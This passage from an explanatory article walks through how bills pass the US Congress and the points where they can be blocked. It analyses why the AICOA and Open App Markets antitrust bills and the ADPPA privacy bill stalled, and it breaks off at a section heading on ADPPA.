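# Why bipartisan tech regulation bills stall in the US Congress, and what this predicts for AI safety law

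## How does a bill pass Congress, and where can it be stopped?

Since 2021, members of both parties in the US Congress have backed bills to regulate how the largest technology companies treat rivals that depend on their platforms, use personal data, and protect children. Several of these bills won large majorities in committee, and a few won them in a full chamber. Most then died, and some of those that survived were much weaker by the end. Proposals to regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models are now before Congress. Their prospects depend a good deal on why the earlier bills failed, which is hard to judge without knowing how Congress passes bills.

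Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 members and a Senate with 100. It works in numbered two-year terms, also called Congresses. The 117th began in January 2021, the 118th in January 2023, and the 119th ends on January 3, 2027. A bill dies if it doesn't complete every step before the end of the Congress in which it was introduced, and its sponsor then has to start over.

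### An imaginary bill

Suppose a representative introduces the Feed Choice Act, which would require large social media platforms to offer users a feed ranked without using their personal data. Its drafters face two questions that come up in almost every tech bill.

One question is whether the federal law would override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A preemptive Feed Choice Act would stop California from enforcing its own statute on feed ranking. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. If the act required platforms to offer the plain feed on request, Vermont could still require it as the default. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further, so Vermont could not require the plain feed as the default.

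The other question is who enforces the law. A private right of action lets individuals, not only government agencies, sue a company for breaking it. With one, a user whose platform ignored her choice of feed could sue the company herself instead of waiting for the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, to act.

### Through the House

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the usual route in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) and cautions that many bills do not follow it. The Speaker, who leads the House majority, refers each new bill to a committee on the advice of the chamber's parliamentarian. The Feed Choice Act would go to Energy and Commerce, which handles consumer protection. If the act let users sue, the Speaker might also send that part to the Judiciary Committee, and the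 bill would then need two chairs to cooperate.

Every committee receives far more bills than it can examine. The chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the few that get a hearing, where invited witnesses testify, or a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. A bill can advance without a hearing but rarely without a markup. The chair normally also chooses the text for the markup, which may be a new draft instead of the bill as introduced.

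Committee chairs seldom hold a markup unless they expect the bill to pass, so a lopsided committee vote is weaker evidence of support than it looks. It is poor evidence of what members on other committees think, and even poorer evidence of what party leaders think.

If a majority agrees, the committee reports the bill to the full House, usually with a committee report that explains the provisions, lists the recorded votes and estimates the cost. The bill counts as reported only when the committee files it, which can be some time after the vote. It then joins a calendar, a list of bills eligible for debate, but being listed doesn't guarantee a debate. When the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, 285 measures were still pending on the House's calendars and 500 on the Senate's, according to the *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) in the Congressional Record, the official journal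 of proceedings.

House majority leaders choose which bills leave the calendar and which of two procedures to use. They bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. This works for bills that almost nobody opposes. For contested bills, leaders ask the House Rules Committee for a special rule, a resolution that sets the length of debate and lists the permitted amendments, often none. The House can then adopt the rule and pass the bill, each by majority vote. Nine of the committee's 13 members come from the majority party, and the committee generally acts on behalf of that party's leaders.

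### Through the Senate

The Feed Choice Act now starts again in a Senate committee, under a different chair. If it gets out of committee, it must pass the full Senate, where leaders have less power than in the House and individual members have much more.

The Senate can take up and pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. Senators who plan to object usually tell their party leaders beforehand, which is called placing a hold. After an objection, supporters can still use a slower procedure, but the delay is often enough to stop a minor bill.

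The slow way begins when the majority leader moves to proceed to the bill. Senators can debate that motion without limit, and then the bill itself. To end debate, supporters need cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes two session days later, and if 60 senators agree, further consideration is limited to 30 hours. Passage then takes a simple majority. Supporters may therefore need 60 votes twice, on the motion to proceed and on the bill.

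Even a bill with 70 supporters takes up limited floor time. The Senate met for about 800 hours in 2024, and two full rounds of post-cloture debate on one bill could use 60 of them. Nominations compete for the same hours and need only a simple majority for cloture. A majority leader might therefore decline to spend a week on the Feed Choice Act without opposing it.

### One text, one signature

Both chambers must pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first one's version. If the Senate amends the Feed Choice Act, the House can agree, refuse, or send back a counterproposal, and the exchange continues until one side accepts. The textbook alternative, now rare, is a conference committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate a compromise that neither chamber may amend. Between January 2021 and August 2026, official tallies show conference reports only in 2023, when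 the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) counted one in each chamber. Reconciling two texts is different from budget reconciliation, a special procedure that lets certain tax and spending measures pass the Senate without 60 votes.

The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the president from returning it. Congress can override a veto with the support of two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. According to the Congressional Record's yearly counts, presidents vetoed 15 measures between January 2021 and August 2026, and Congress overrode none of them.

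The table lists the points at which one person or a minority can stop the Feed Choice Act.

| Point | Who can stop the bill | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | The chair, by scheduling no markup | A discharge petition, which needs the signatures of 218 members |
| House floor schedule | The Speaker | The same petition |
| House Rules Committee | Seven of 13 members | Suspension of the rules, with two-thirds of the House |
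| Senate committee | The chair | Procedural steps that put a bill straight on the Senate calendar |
| Senate floor schedule | The majority leader | Offering the text as an amendment to another bill |
| Cloture on the motion to proceed | 41 senators | Unanimous consent |
| Cloture on the bill | 41 senators | A negotiated agreement on debate and amendments |
| Presidential veto | The president, with just over a third of either chamber | None |

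A bill can therefore be stopped at eight points, and at five of them one person decides. A Senate amendment adds a ninth, because the Speaker must then schedule the bill again. A single senator can also block passage by unanimous consent, and just over a third of the House can block passage under suspension of the rules, but the bill can still go through the regular process. These decisions are not fully independent, because the Rules Committee seldom defies the Speaker and committee chairs answer to the same party leaders. Nobody in the table can make the bill pass on their own, but most of them can stop it by doing nothing, and they don't have to give a reason.

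### Must-pass bills

Many proposals avoid the usual route because members attach them to must-pass bills, which Congress can hardly let fail. These are chiefly the annual spending and defence bills, and they make up much of the text that Congress enacts. The National Archives' *Public Laws*, the official list for the current session, contained 77 laws as of November 23, 2026. Two spending acts account for 735 of the 1,126 pages, while 54 of the laws take up two pages or fewer and cover matters such as land transfers, a medal and the renaming of a trails centre.

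The political scientists Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, traced how bills become law as part of other bills. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress. One passed the House and none became law on its own, but the substance of at least 11 became law in other people's bills, most often the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024. Technology measures also became law this way, including Senator Gary Peters's Digital Defense Content Provenance Act.

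A measure is easiest to attach to a larger bill on a similar subject. Senator John Cornyn of Texas got language from 12 bills into larger laws, and nearly all of it concerned the armed forces or national security. Only one of the seven bills he passed separately concerned those subjects. House rules generally bar amendments on a different subject unless the special rule waives the bar, which returns the decision to the leadership. The Senate is less strict before cloture, but afterwards it allows only germane amendments. A mandate on social media feeds would therefore need powerful supporters to get into a defence bill.

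### How often bills become law

| Congress | Introduced | Reported by committee | Became law | Laws as share of introduced | Laws as share of reported (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–22) | 15,233 | 917 | 362 | 2.4% | 39% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 16,554 | 1,404 | 274 | 1.7% | 20% |
| 119th, to August 31, 2026 | 15,983 | 1,050 | 102 | 0.6% | 10% |

The figures cover bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law, and count a measure as reported only if a committee of its own chamber reported it. The figures for the 117th Congress are the sum of those in the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2022) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2023). Those for the 118th combine the two tallies cited above, and those for the 119th combine the *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) and the *Résumé of Congressional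 Activity* (2026). The numbers of laws come from the National Archives' lists for the *117th Congress*, the *118th Congress* and the *119th Congress*. Some laws were never reported by a committee, so the true share of reported bills that became law is lower than the maximum given in the last column.

The figures for the 119th Congress will improve because presidents sign many laws late in a Congress. The 118th produced 34 laws in its first session and 240 in its second. Pew Research Center counted 36 partway through the 117th, a tenth of the final number. The 119th had produced 149 laws by November 23, a little over 0.9 percent of the bills introduced by the end of August and at most 14 percent of those reported.

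The share of introduced bills that become law is a poor measure of how much Congress passes, because introducing a bill takes so little effort. Brookings (2024) counted 3,038 measures introduced in the Senate in 2013–14 and 5,428 in 2021–22, so the share would have fallen even if Congress had passed the same number of laws in both periods. On one day in March 2023, Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills, which Volden and Wiseman sensibly treat as one.

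Committees of the 118th Congress reported 50% more bills than their predecessors, but fewer bills became law. Axios, in *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), attributed the low total to brinkmanship over budget deadlines and infighting among House Republicans, who removed their own Speaker. Whatever the causes, the additional losses came after committee approval. A tech bill that dies after clearing its committee is therefore not unusual. Most reported bills die, even though most demand far less and face far weaker opponents than tech bills do.

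All these percentages count a bill as a failure if it was absorbed into a larger law. Volden and Wiseman instead credit the sponsor when a larger law includes a substantial portion of the bill's text. The University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* quotes their conclusion that the 118th Congress embedded "hundreds more" bills in larger packages. If that means 300, the success rate for introduced bills roughly doubles but is still low, at about 3.5 percent.

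Nearly all bills fail to become law, so from here on "stalled" describes only a bill that won a vote in committee or in a full chamber before the Congress ended without enacting it, either alone or as part of another law. A bill that never got a markup has not stalled, and one still awaiting action in December 2026 is pending until that Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Dilution means removing or weakening a bill's binding provisions before it passes. For example, if Congress had reduced the Feed Choice Act to an instruction for the Federal Trade Commission to study feeds and then passed it, the bill would have been diluted even though it became law.

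A bipartisan bill has sponsors and votes from both parties, but not necessarily a majority of each. A committee can approve one by a wide margin while half of one party's members vote no. Even this limited support seems close to necessary for a bill to become law. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was the most effective senator of the 118th Congress on Volden and Wiseman's scale, with 15 bills enacted. All of them except measures naming Michigan post offices had a Republican cosponsor, but so did many bills that were never enacted.

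## Why did the platform competition bills die after clearing committee?

Two of the tech bills that have stalled since 2021 came close to changing how the largest platforms do business, and both grew out of a House investigation. In June 2019 the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee, led by David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat, began investigating Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Members of both parties took part, but the Democratic majority released the final report on its own in October 2020, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *U.S. house report on competition in digital markets* (2020). The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) concluded that Google had used its search monopoly to promote its own inferior services and push rivals down the page, and that Amazon favored itself over competing sellers in the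 Buy Box, the button that lets shoppers buy with one click.

In June 2021 the committee approved six bills in a two-day markup. Clifford Chance's *House Judiciary Committee Passes Six Antitrust Bills Targeting Tech Platforms* (2021) summarises them. Four applied only to the largest platforms and would have banned self-preferencing, made it easier to break the companies up, restricted their acquisitions, and required them to let users move their data to rivals. The other two dealt with antitrust enforcement in general. One changed the fees companies pay to notify the government of a merger, and the other let state attorneys general keep their antitrust suits in the court where they filed them.

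The committee votes were close. The break-up bill passed 21 to 20 with four of the committee's Democrats opposed, according to POLITICO's *House panel approves plan to help break up tech giants* (2021). The self-preferencing bill passed 24 to 20, with members of both parties on each side, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Policy Briefing* found wider support only for the two general bills. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, never brought the four platform bills to the floor. Her party was divided over them, and the sceptics included members from California, where most of the companies have their headquarters.

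### What the two Senate bills would have done

The Senate took up the self-preferencing idea in October 2021 as the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, or AICOA. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it with Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee. The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2021) lists six Democratic and six Republican sponsors. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored a companion bill on app stores, the Open App Markets Act.

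| | AICOA (S. 2992) | Open App Markets Act (S. 2710) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary vote | 16–6, January 2022 | 20–2, February 2022 |
| Who was covered | Platforms with 50 million monthly US users or 100,000 US business users, whose owner had sales or a market value above $550 billion or a billion users worldwide, and on which businesses depended to reach customers | Owners of app stores with more than 50 million US users |
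| Companies likely to qualify | Alphabet (Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (Facebook), Microsoft, ByteDance (TikTok) | Apple, Google |
| Main bans | Ten practices, including self-preferencing and using a business customer's private data to compete with it | Forcing developers to use the store's payment system, blocking apps from outside the store, ranking the owner's apps unfairly |
| Who could sue | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | The same, plus developers, for triple damages |

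The AICOA column is based on *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (Sykes, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, and uses the thresholds in the draft that Klobuchar released in May 2022.

Under existing antitrust law, a plaintiff must normally define a market and show that the defendant has power in it. AICOA replaced that step with size thresholds and a test of whether the platform could restrict a business's access to its customers. Supporters considered these reasonable proxies for a gatekeeper's power. Critics called them arbitrary, since a company's market value is weak evidence of whether it can harm competition.

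The ten bans also differed in who had to prove what. If Apple enforced its App Store terms against one music service but not against a similar one, the government would have had to show that this materially harmed competition. If Amazon stopped a merchant from seeing data on its own sales, the government would not have needed to show any harm, but Amazon could have defended itself by proving that there was none. For all ten, a company could also have defended itself on the grounds that it had acted to protect privacy, security or the platform's basic functioning. "Materially harm" had no settled meaning in antitrust law, so courts would have had to define it.

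The Senate's *Open App Markets Act* (2021) was easier to understand. It would have let iPhone owners install apps from outside Apple's store and let game developers bill customers without using Apple's payment system. The committee also softened the bill before reporting it. A company that claimed a security reason for a restriction would originally have needed "clear and convincing" evidence, but the reported version required only that the claim be more likely true than not.

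### Yes votes with conditions

Committee support for AICOA was weaker than the 16 to 6 vote suggests. Every Democrat and five Republicans voted yes, but several of those votes came with conditions. Don't Break What Works (2022), a campaign run by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for the large platforms, collected the senators' remarks during the markup. Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware, Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Alex Padilla of California wanted changes before they would back the bill on the floor. Dianne Feinstein, the other California senator, told the committee "I will oppose this bill today" and then voted yes. John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican sponsor, expected the text to change and threatened to withdraw his support if he was not in the room when it did. Ted Cruz of Texas also voted yes despite concerns.

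Six of the sixteen yes votes were therefore qualified, which leaves at most ten unqualified yes votes on a committee of 22. The campaign had an interest in choosing the least friendly quotations, but Tracy's *Senate Panel Approves Antitrust Bill Restricting Big Tech Platforms*, a Wall Street Journal report on the same meeting, shows the same pattern. Several senators from both parties complained that the bill had never had a hearing of its own.

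Feinstein objected to a law aimed at a handful of companies, most of them in her state. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, thought platforms that faced penalties for treating outside sellers badly might stop hosting them, which would hurt small businesses and strengthen the largest platforms. Coons worried about privacy, security and American competitiveness with China, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, thought the bill might force American companies to share data with firms controlled by the Chinese Communist Party.

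The sponsors could meet many of these objections by editing the text. At the markup, they extended the bill to large foreign-owned platforms such as TikTok so that it would not burden only American companies. They also exempted paid subscriptions such as Amazon Prime and let platforms ask for a user's consent before sharing data. Klobuchar's May draft cut the maximum penalty from 15 to 10 percent of a company's US revenue, excluded telecommunications and financial firms, and added an exception for serious cybersecurity risks.

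*How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades*, a Los Angeles Times article that drew on 45 interviews, reports that Klobuchar's office counted more than 150 changes. But it also reports that Coons, Leahy and Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, proposed adjustments from February onwards, many of which the companies had raised first, and found her staff unwilling to compromise much. Kennedy told allies he was withdrawing his support. He later said of senators that trying to "force feed them" does not work, because "they just either gag or spit it out."

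### The content-moderation split

Editing could not settle one objection, which concerned the ban on discriminatory enforcement of a platform's terms of service. Companies rely on these terms for content moderation, which includes removing hate speech, false medical claims or whole accounts. Many Republicans believe that platforms use content moderation to suppress conservatives.

At the January markup, Cruz said he supported the bill because he thought it would help against "censorship", while Padilla warned that it might hamper efforts against hate speech and misinformation. Both voted for it. *Senators Ask Amy Klobuchar To Fix The Content Moderation Loophole* (2022), a Techdirt blog post that opposed this part of the bill, reported that Cruz hoped it would "unleash the trial lawyers" against internet companies. That hope seems inconsistent with the text, since only government enforcers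 could sue under AICOA.

The disagreement was already visible in the House in June 2021, when the committee rejected an amendment by Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, to protect content moderation explicitly. According to Sykes's report, members gave opposite reasons for voting no. Cicilline said the amendment was unnecessary because the bill had nothing to do with moderation. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, feared that platforms would use the protection to discriminate against conservatives.

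In June 2022 four Democratic senators, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Ron Wyden of Oregon, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, wrote to Klobuchar asking for much the same protection. They supported the bill's aims, according to The Hill's *Four Senate Democrats push Klobuchar to revise antitrust bill*, but proposed adding a sentence stating that the terms-of-service ban created no liability for moderating content. Klobuchar's spokesperson said the bill would not affect moderation but that the senator was open to reasonable suggestions. Cicilline called the worry "not a serious criticism". Among advocacy groups, Free Press and the Center for Democracy and Technology shared the senators' concern, while Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future dismissed it.

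The sponsors had the stronger legal argument, though not by a wide margin. The ban covered only "similarly situated business users", so a person suspended for an abusive post could not have relied on it. It also applied only where the discrimination materially harmed competition. In a reply to the four senators, Cicilline (2022) argued that courts already read this as harm to the competitive process, which the removal of one account would rarely cause. But a partisan news site that sells advertising might count as a business user, and a state attorney general could have tried to bring such a case. Sykes concluded that the effect was unclear.

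What each side believed mattered more for the vote count than the legal answer. Adding a clarifying sentence would have lost Republican votes, but leaving it out lost Democratic ones. The Los Angeles Times reported that Klobuchar's staff negotiated new language with the four senators, but that this trade-off killed the bill. *Confusion Can Make for Good Politics but Bad Economics* (Albrecht, 2022), a critical opinion piece, pointed out that Klobuchar had been reluctant to write either Cruz's reading or a reassurance for Wyden into the bill. The ambiguity had helped her get 16 votes in committee, but she needed 60 on the floor, and by then both sides had noticed it.

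### The campaign against the bills

The companies lobbied heavily against the bills. In September 2022, Edgerton and Birnbaum reported in *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress’ most aggressive oversight* that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since the start of 2021. By December, the Los Angeles Times put the total above $100 million. These figures overstate what the companies spent on AICOA, because lobbying disclosures give each company's quarterly total without breaking it down by bill.

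Advertising is easier to tie to the two bills. The Los Angeles Times, citing the tracking firm AdImpact, reported that opponents spent $130 million on ads, against $2 million from smaller tech companies and consumer groups supporting the bills. The opponents' ads ran mainly in states with close Senate races, such as Georgia, New Hampshire and Arizona, and argued that the bills would wreck Google Search and Amazon Prime. Amazon and a nonprofit with tech funding flew in small-business owners. Google enlisted former national security officials on its payroll to warn that the bills would endanger the country, and Apple funded a group that said the bills would expose phones to hackers. Among supporters, Yelp, DuckDuckGo and Proton met advocacy groups every Friday to plan, and Rupert Murdoch's companies, which have long fought Google, lobbied Republicans.

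The campaign's effect is clearest in the push to delay a vote. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Mark Kelly of Arizona, Democrats facing re-election that November, urged Senate leaders to wait until after the election. Delay suited the companies because Republicans were likely to win the House, and their leader there, Kevin McCarthy, publicly opposed the bills.

It is harder to say how many senators the campaign persuaded. Many of the objections that Coons and others raised had come from the companies first, but a senator can repeat a lobbyist's point because it is a good one. Some of the academics who pressed the moderation argument had received money from Google, but Padilla had already made the same argument in January. The wider evidence on what lobbying achieves is mixed.

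### Did the votes exist?

By March 2022, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's office had promised to bring the legislation to the floor if its advocates could show they had the 60 votes needed for cloture. On July 26, Schumer told donors at a Washington fundraiser that AICOA was a "high priority" but lacked those votes, according to PYMNTS's *Schumer Voices Doubts That Big Tech Bill Will Pass* (2022). In September, a spokesperson said Schumer still planned to hold a vote. He never held one, neither bill made it into the year-end spending package, and both died when the 117th Congress ended.

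Supporters say Schumer withheld a vote they would have won. Klobuchar told Bloomberg in September that she was confident the bill would pass once it reached the floor, and Cicilline called the decision not to hold a vote "just wrong". CCIA says the bill never had enough votes. In December, Don't Break What Works (2022) blamed unresolved concerns in both parties about privacy, security and moderation, and quoted the bill's lead Republican proponent, who had called the moderation changes "a nonstarter". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued in September that the bill would already be law if supporters had enough votes. This is a poor argument because Schumer could decline to schedule a vote however many supporters the bill had.

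A cloture vote, even a failed one, would have settled the question by putting every senator on record. Without one, the best evidence would be each side's private vote counts, with names and dates. Grassley counted 20 Republicans in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that total is of little use without knowing who they were, when they committed and to which text. Schumer's remark shows what he was prepared to tell donors, but a leader who had other reasons to avoid the vote might have said the same thing.

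Democrats and their independent allies held 50 seats. With the 20 Republicans Grassley counted, the bill could have lost ten of those 50 votes and still reached 60. But at least eleven Democrats had asked for changes or a delay: the four who signed the June letter, five on the committee (Coons, Feinstein, Leahy, Ossoff and Padilla), and Hassan and Kelly. If all eleven had voted no, the bill would have had 59 votes. The Los Angeles Times also reported that more Republicans withdrew their support after Grassley made his count.

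Most of the eleven probably would not have voted against the bill. Schatz and Wyden had pledged to support it if Klobuchar changed it, and every Democrat with doubts had voted yes in committee. This is the best point in the supporters' favour, since opposing a popular bill in public is harder than asking privately for a delay. But a yes vote in committee carries little risk when the senator expects another chance to change the text, and a floor vote might have been the last chance to do so.

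On balance, the record supports CCIA's view of the numbers, though not all of its reasons. Sixty senators may well have been willing to vote for some version of AICOA, but there is little sign that 60 would have voted for the same version, and Klobuchar could bring only one to the floor. The supporters' complaint is still fair in one respect, because Schumer asked them to prove in advance a majority that might have formed only once a vote was scheduled.

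The moderation dispute alone doesn't easily explain why the Open App Markets Act failed. The bill had no terms-of-service clause and passed the committee 20 to 2, but it never got a floor vote. It faced the same majority leader and crowded calendar as AICOA, and two of the same opponents. None of the press accounts gives a vote count for it, so it may also have been short of 60, but its committee vote makes that less likely than for AICOA.

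Even if the Senate had passed the bills, they would have gone to the House, where leaders had not scheduled votes on the House committee's own platform bills in more than a year.

### What passed instead

Congress did include three narrower antitrust measures in its December 2022 spending package. Two had started in the House antitrust package of June 2021. One of these raised the fees for notifying the government of very large mergers and lowered them for small ones, which brought more money to the agencies that review mergers. The other was the bill that let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the court of their choice. The third measure required merging companies to disclose subsidies from hostile foreign governments. According to the Los Angeles Times, this was the first time in decades that Congress had voted to expand antitrust enforcement.

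The business lobby's positions in 2021 foreshadowed this outcome. In a letter on the House markup, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed all four platform bills, opposed the state venue bill as drafted, and supported the merger fee bill. Congress enacted the venue and merger fee bills but none of the platform bills. The new laws help enforcers bring cases under existing antitrust statutes but create no new duties for platforms.

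The European Union adopted the Digital Markets Act the same year. The law restricts self-preferencing and requires the largest platforms to open parts of their services to competitors. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft all had to change how they operate in Europe. American supporters took this as a sign that similar rules would eventually reach the United States, but opponents now cite the European law as a reason to avoid them.

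### The 2026 bill

Klobuchar reintroduced AICOA in 2023, but the Judiciary Committee did not take it up. The Open App Markets Act was reintroduced in June 2025, and the pending version applies only to companies that control both an app store and the operating system it runs on.

Grassley, who now chairs the Judiciary Committee, reintroduced AICOA with Klobuchar on June 10, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), S. 4746, has four other sponsors, three Democrats and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley. The new text drops the market-value threshold. It covers platforms whose owner averages at least $175 billion in annual revenue and that reach either 34 percent of Americans over 12 each month or 34 percent of households as paying subscribers. The libertarian magazine Reason lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the companies covered.

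The sponsors have addressed the China objection more thoroughly this time. The bill gives no rights to companies controlled by the Chinese government, and it may not be read in a way that would likely send users' data to that government. But the sponsors have made it harder for companies to defend their conduct on privacy or security grounds, although Coons and Leahy had wanted it to be easier for platforms to protect both. A company that raises this defense must now prove it by clear and convincing evidence and produce records from the time of the decision, while the 2021 bill as introduced required only a preponderance of the evidence.

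The bill still contains the terms-of-service ban and does not explicitly protect moderation. Under one clause, nothing in the bill limits First Amendment rights or the application of any other law. Cicilline relied on a similar clause in 2022 to argue that existing protections for moderation would survive, and critics replied that it didn't settle the matter. Grassley's announcement again listed "censorship" among the abuses the bill would address, while Klobuchar spoke of monopoly and small businesses. The sponsors still describe the bill's purpose differently, and the disagreement that cost them Democratic votes in 2022 is unresolved.

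Industry groups opposed the bill before its official announcement. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and more than 30 other signatories wrote to Grassley that the bill singles out a few companies without requiring proof of market power. They also argued that the antitrust cases against Google show that existing law is sufficient. NetChoice, a trade group, said the bill would threaten features such as maps in search results.

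In September, CCIA's *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026) put the cost of complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act at roughly a hundred times the €1.41 million per platform per year that the European Commission had projected. It also argued that investment in AI companies proves digital markets are open to newcomers. The regulated companies fund CCIA, and its cost comparison, even if right, leaves out any gains to rivals.

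In April, sixteen organisations urged the committee's leaders to bring the bill back. Supporters this time include Mozilla, Proton and the software company Replit. Grassley can schedule a markup without another chair's permission. If the bill dies with this Congress, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fourth time.

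## Why is there still no comprehensive federal privacy law?

Privacy legislation has come closer to consensus than either of the Senate platform bills. A comprehensive privacy law would set rules for personal data across the whole economy, while existing federal laws cover only health records, banks, credit reports, children under 13 and a few other subjects. Members of both parties and the main business lobbies say Congress should do more. In July 2022 a comprehensive bill cleared its House committee by 53 votes to 2, a wider margin than any platform bill won. The House never voted on it, and two later attempts didn't get as far.

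### Preemption and private suits

According to National Law Review's *Here We Go Again* (2026), each attempt has run into the same two disputes: how far federal law should preempt state privacy laws, and whether individuals should be able to sue over violations (a private right of action). The parties began with nearly opposite positions. In 2021 Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored a bill that let states pass stronger protections and let individuals sue. House Republicans circulated a discussion draft that barred states from going further than federal law and left enforcement to government agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) compares both proposals with the compromise that followed.

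| Proposal | State privacy laws | Private suits | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's bill (2021) | Overrides only weaker ones | Yes | Introduced |
| House Republican draft (2021) | Overrides them | No | Discussion draft |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Overrides them, with exceptions | Yes, after two years | House committee approval, 53–2 |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Overrides them, with exceptions | Yes, at once | House subcommittee; full committee markup cancelled |
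| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Overrides them broadly | No | House subcommittee hearing |

The parties' positions make sense given what each side already has without a federal law. A company that operates nationally must follow every state's rules, so a ceiling is the main thing it stands to gain from Congress. A floor would only add another law to follow. A floor would take nothing from a California Democrat's constituents, but a ceiling could remove protections they already have and stop the state legislature from adding new ones.

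The argument over private suits is about whether anyone would enforce the law. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general "won't take on individual cases". Businesses worry about the cost of litigation, and Republicans have mostly taken their side.

An obvious trade is for Republicans to get the ceiling and Democrats to get the suits. Both bipartisan bills attempted it.

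### The 2022 bargain

Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the committee's senior Republican, sponsored the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, promoted it in the Senate.

Each side accepted limits on the provisions it had won. The bill would have overridden state laws "covered by" its provisions, but it exempted 16 categories of state law, including general consumer protection statutes, and preserved a few laws by name, such as the Illinois act on biometric data. Individuals could have sued for damages in federal court, but only from two years after enactment and after notifying the Federal Trade Commission or their state attorney general. The committee cut that delay from four years to two at the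 markup, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee* (2022).

The bill was also fairly strict about what companies could do with data. They could have collected only the data they needed to provide what a customer had asked for or to serve one of 17 listed purposes. The bill would have banned uses of personal data that discriminate by race, sex or other protected characteristics, and required the largest data holders to assess their algorithms for harm.

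No comprehensive privacy bill had cleared a House committee before the July 20 vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*. The only two no votes came from California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. Eshoo had offered an amendment that would have let states pass stronger protections than the federal law. California members vowed to keep pressing for changes, so some of the 53 yes votes were conditional, as with AICOA.

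### California's objection

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and in 2020 its voters strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. In August 2022, that agency wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi that ADPPA would weaken Californians' rights and could nearly eliminate the agency's ability to do its job (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2022). It asked for a federal minimum and pointed out that federal laws on health records, credit reports and video rentals let states go further. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also objected.

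Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* says that few experts outside the state thought California's law was stronger than ADPPA. It cites a comparison of 25 features by three advocacy groups, which rated ADPPA stronger on 14, California's law stronger on two, and the two about equal on nine. The groups favoured the bill, so their ratings call for some caution, but the main difference is easy to check. California's law mostly gave people ways to opt out, while ADPPA limited what companies could collect in the first place. ADPPA also gave individuals a much broader right to sue, since Californians could sue only over data breaches.

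California had a better argument about the future. Its privacy agency could write new rules as technology changed, while the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) gave federal regulators much narrower rulemaking powers. A federal ceiling on state privacy rules would have kept them fixed until Congress acted again, and Congress had never passed a comprehensive privacy law. ADPPA's sponsors could have strengthened weak provisions, but that would not have satisfied officials who wanted to keep the power to write new rules. The agency also had an interest in protecting its own role. The bill would have let it enforce the federal law, but its director, Ashkan Soltani, said this left "significant uncertainties".

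Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, sided with California on September 1 (Bloomberg Law, *Pelosi Flags California’s Concerns With National Privacy Bill*, 2022). She congratulated Democrats on winning consumers the right to seek damages in court (quoted by the debt collectors' trade group ACA International, 2022), but objected that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's law. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her statement a "potential death knell". Pallone promised to keep building support, but Pelosi never scheduled a vote.

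### Whose refusal killed ADPPA?

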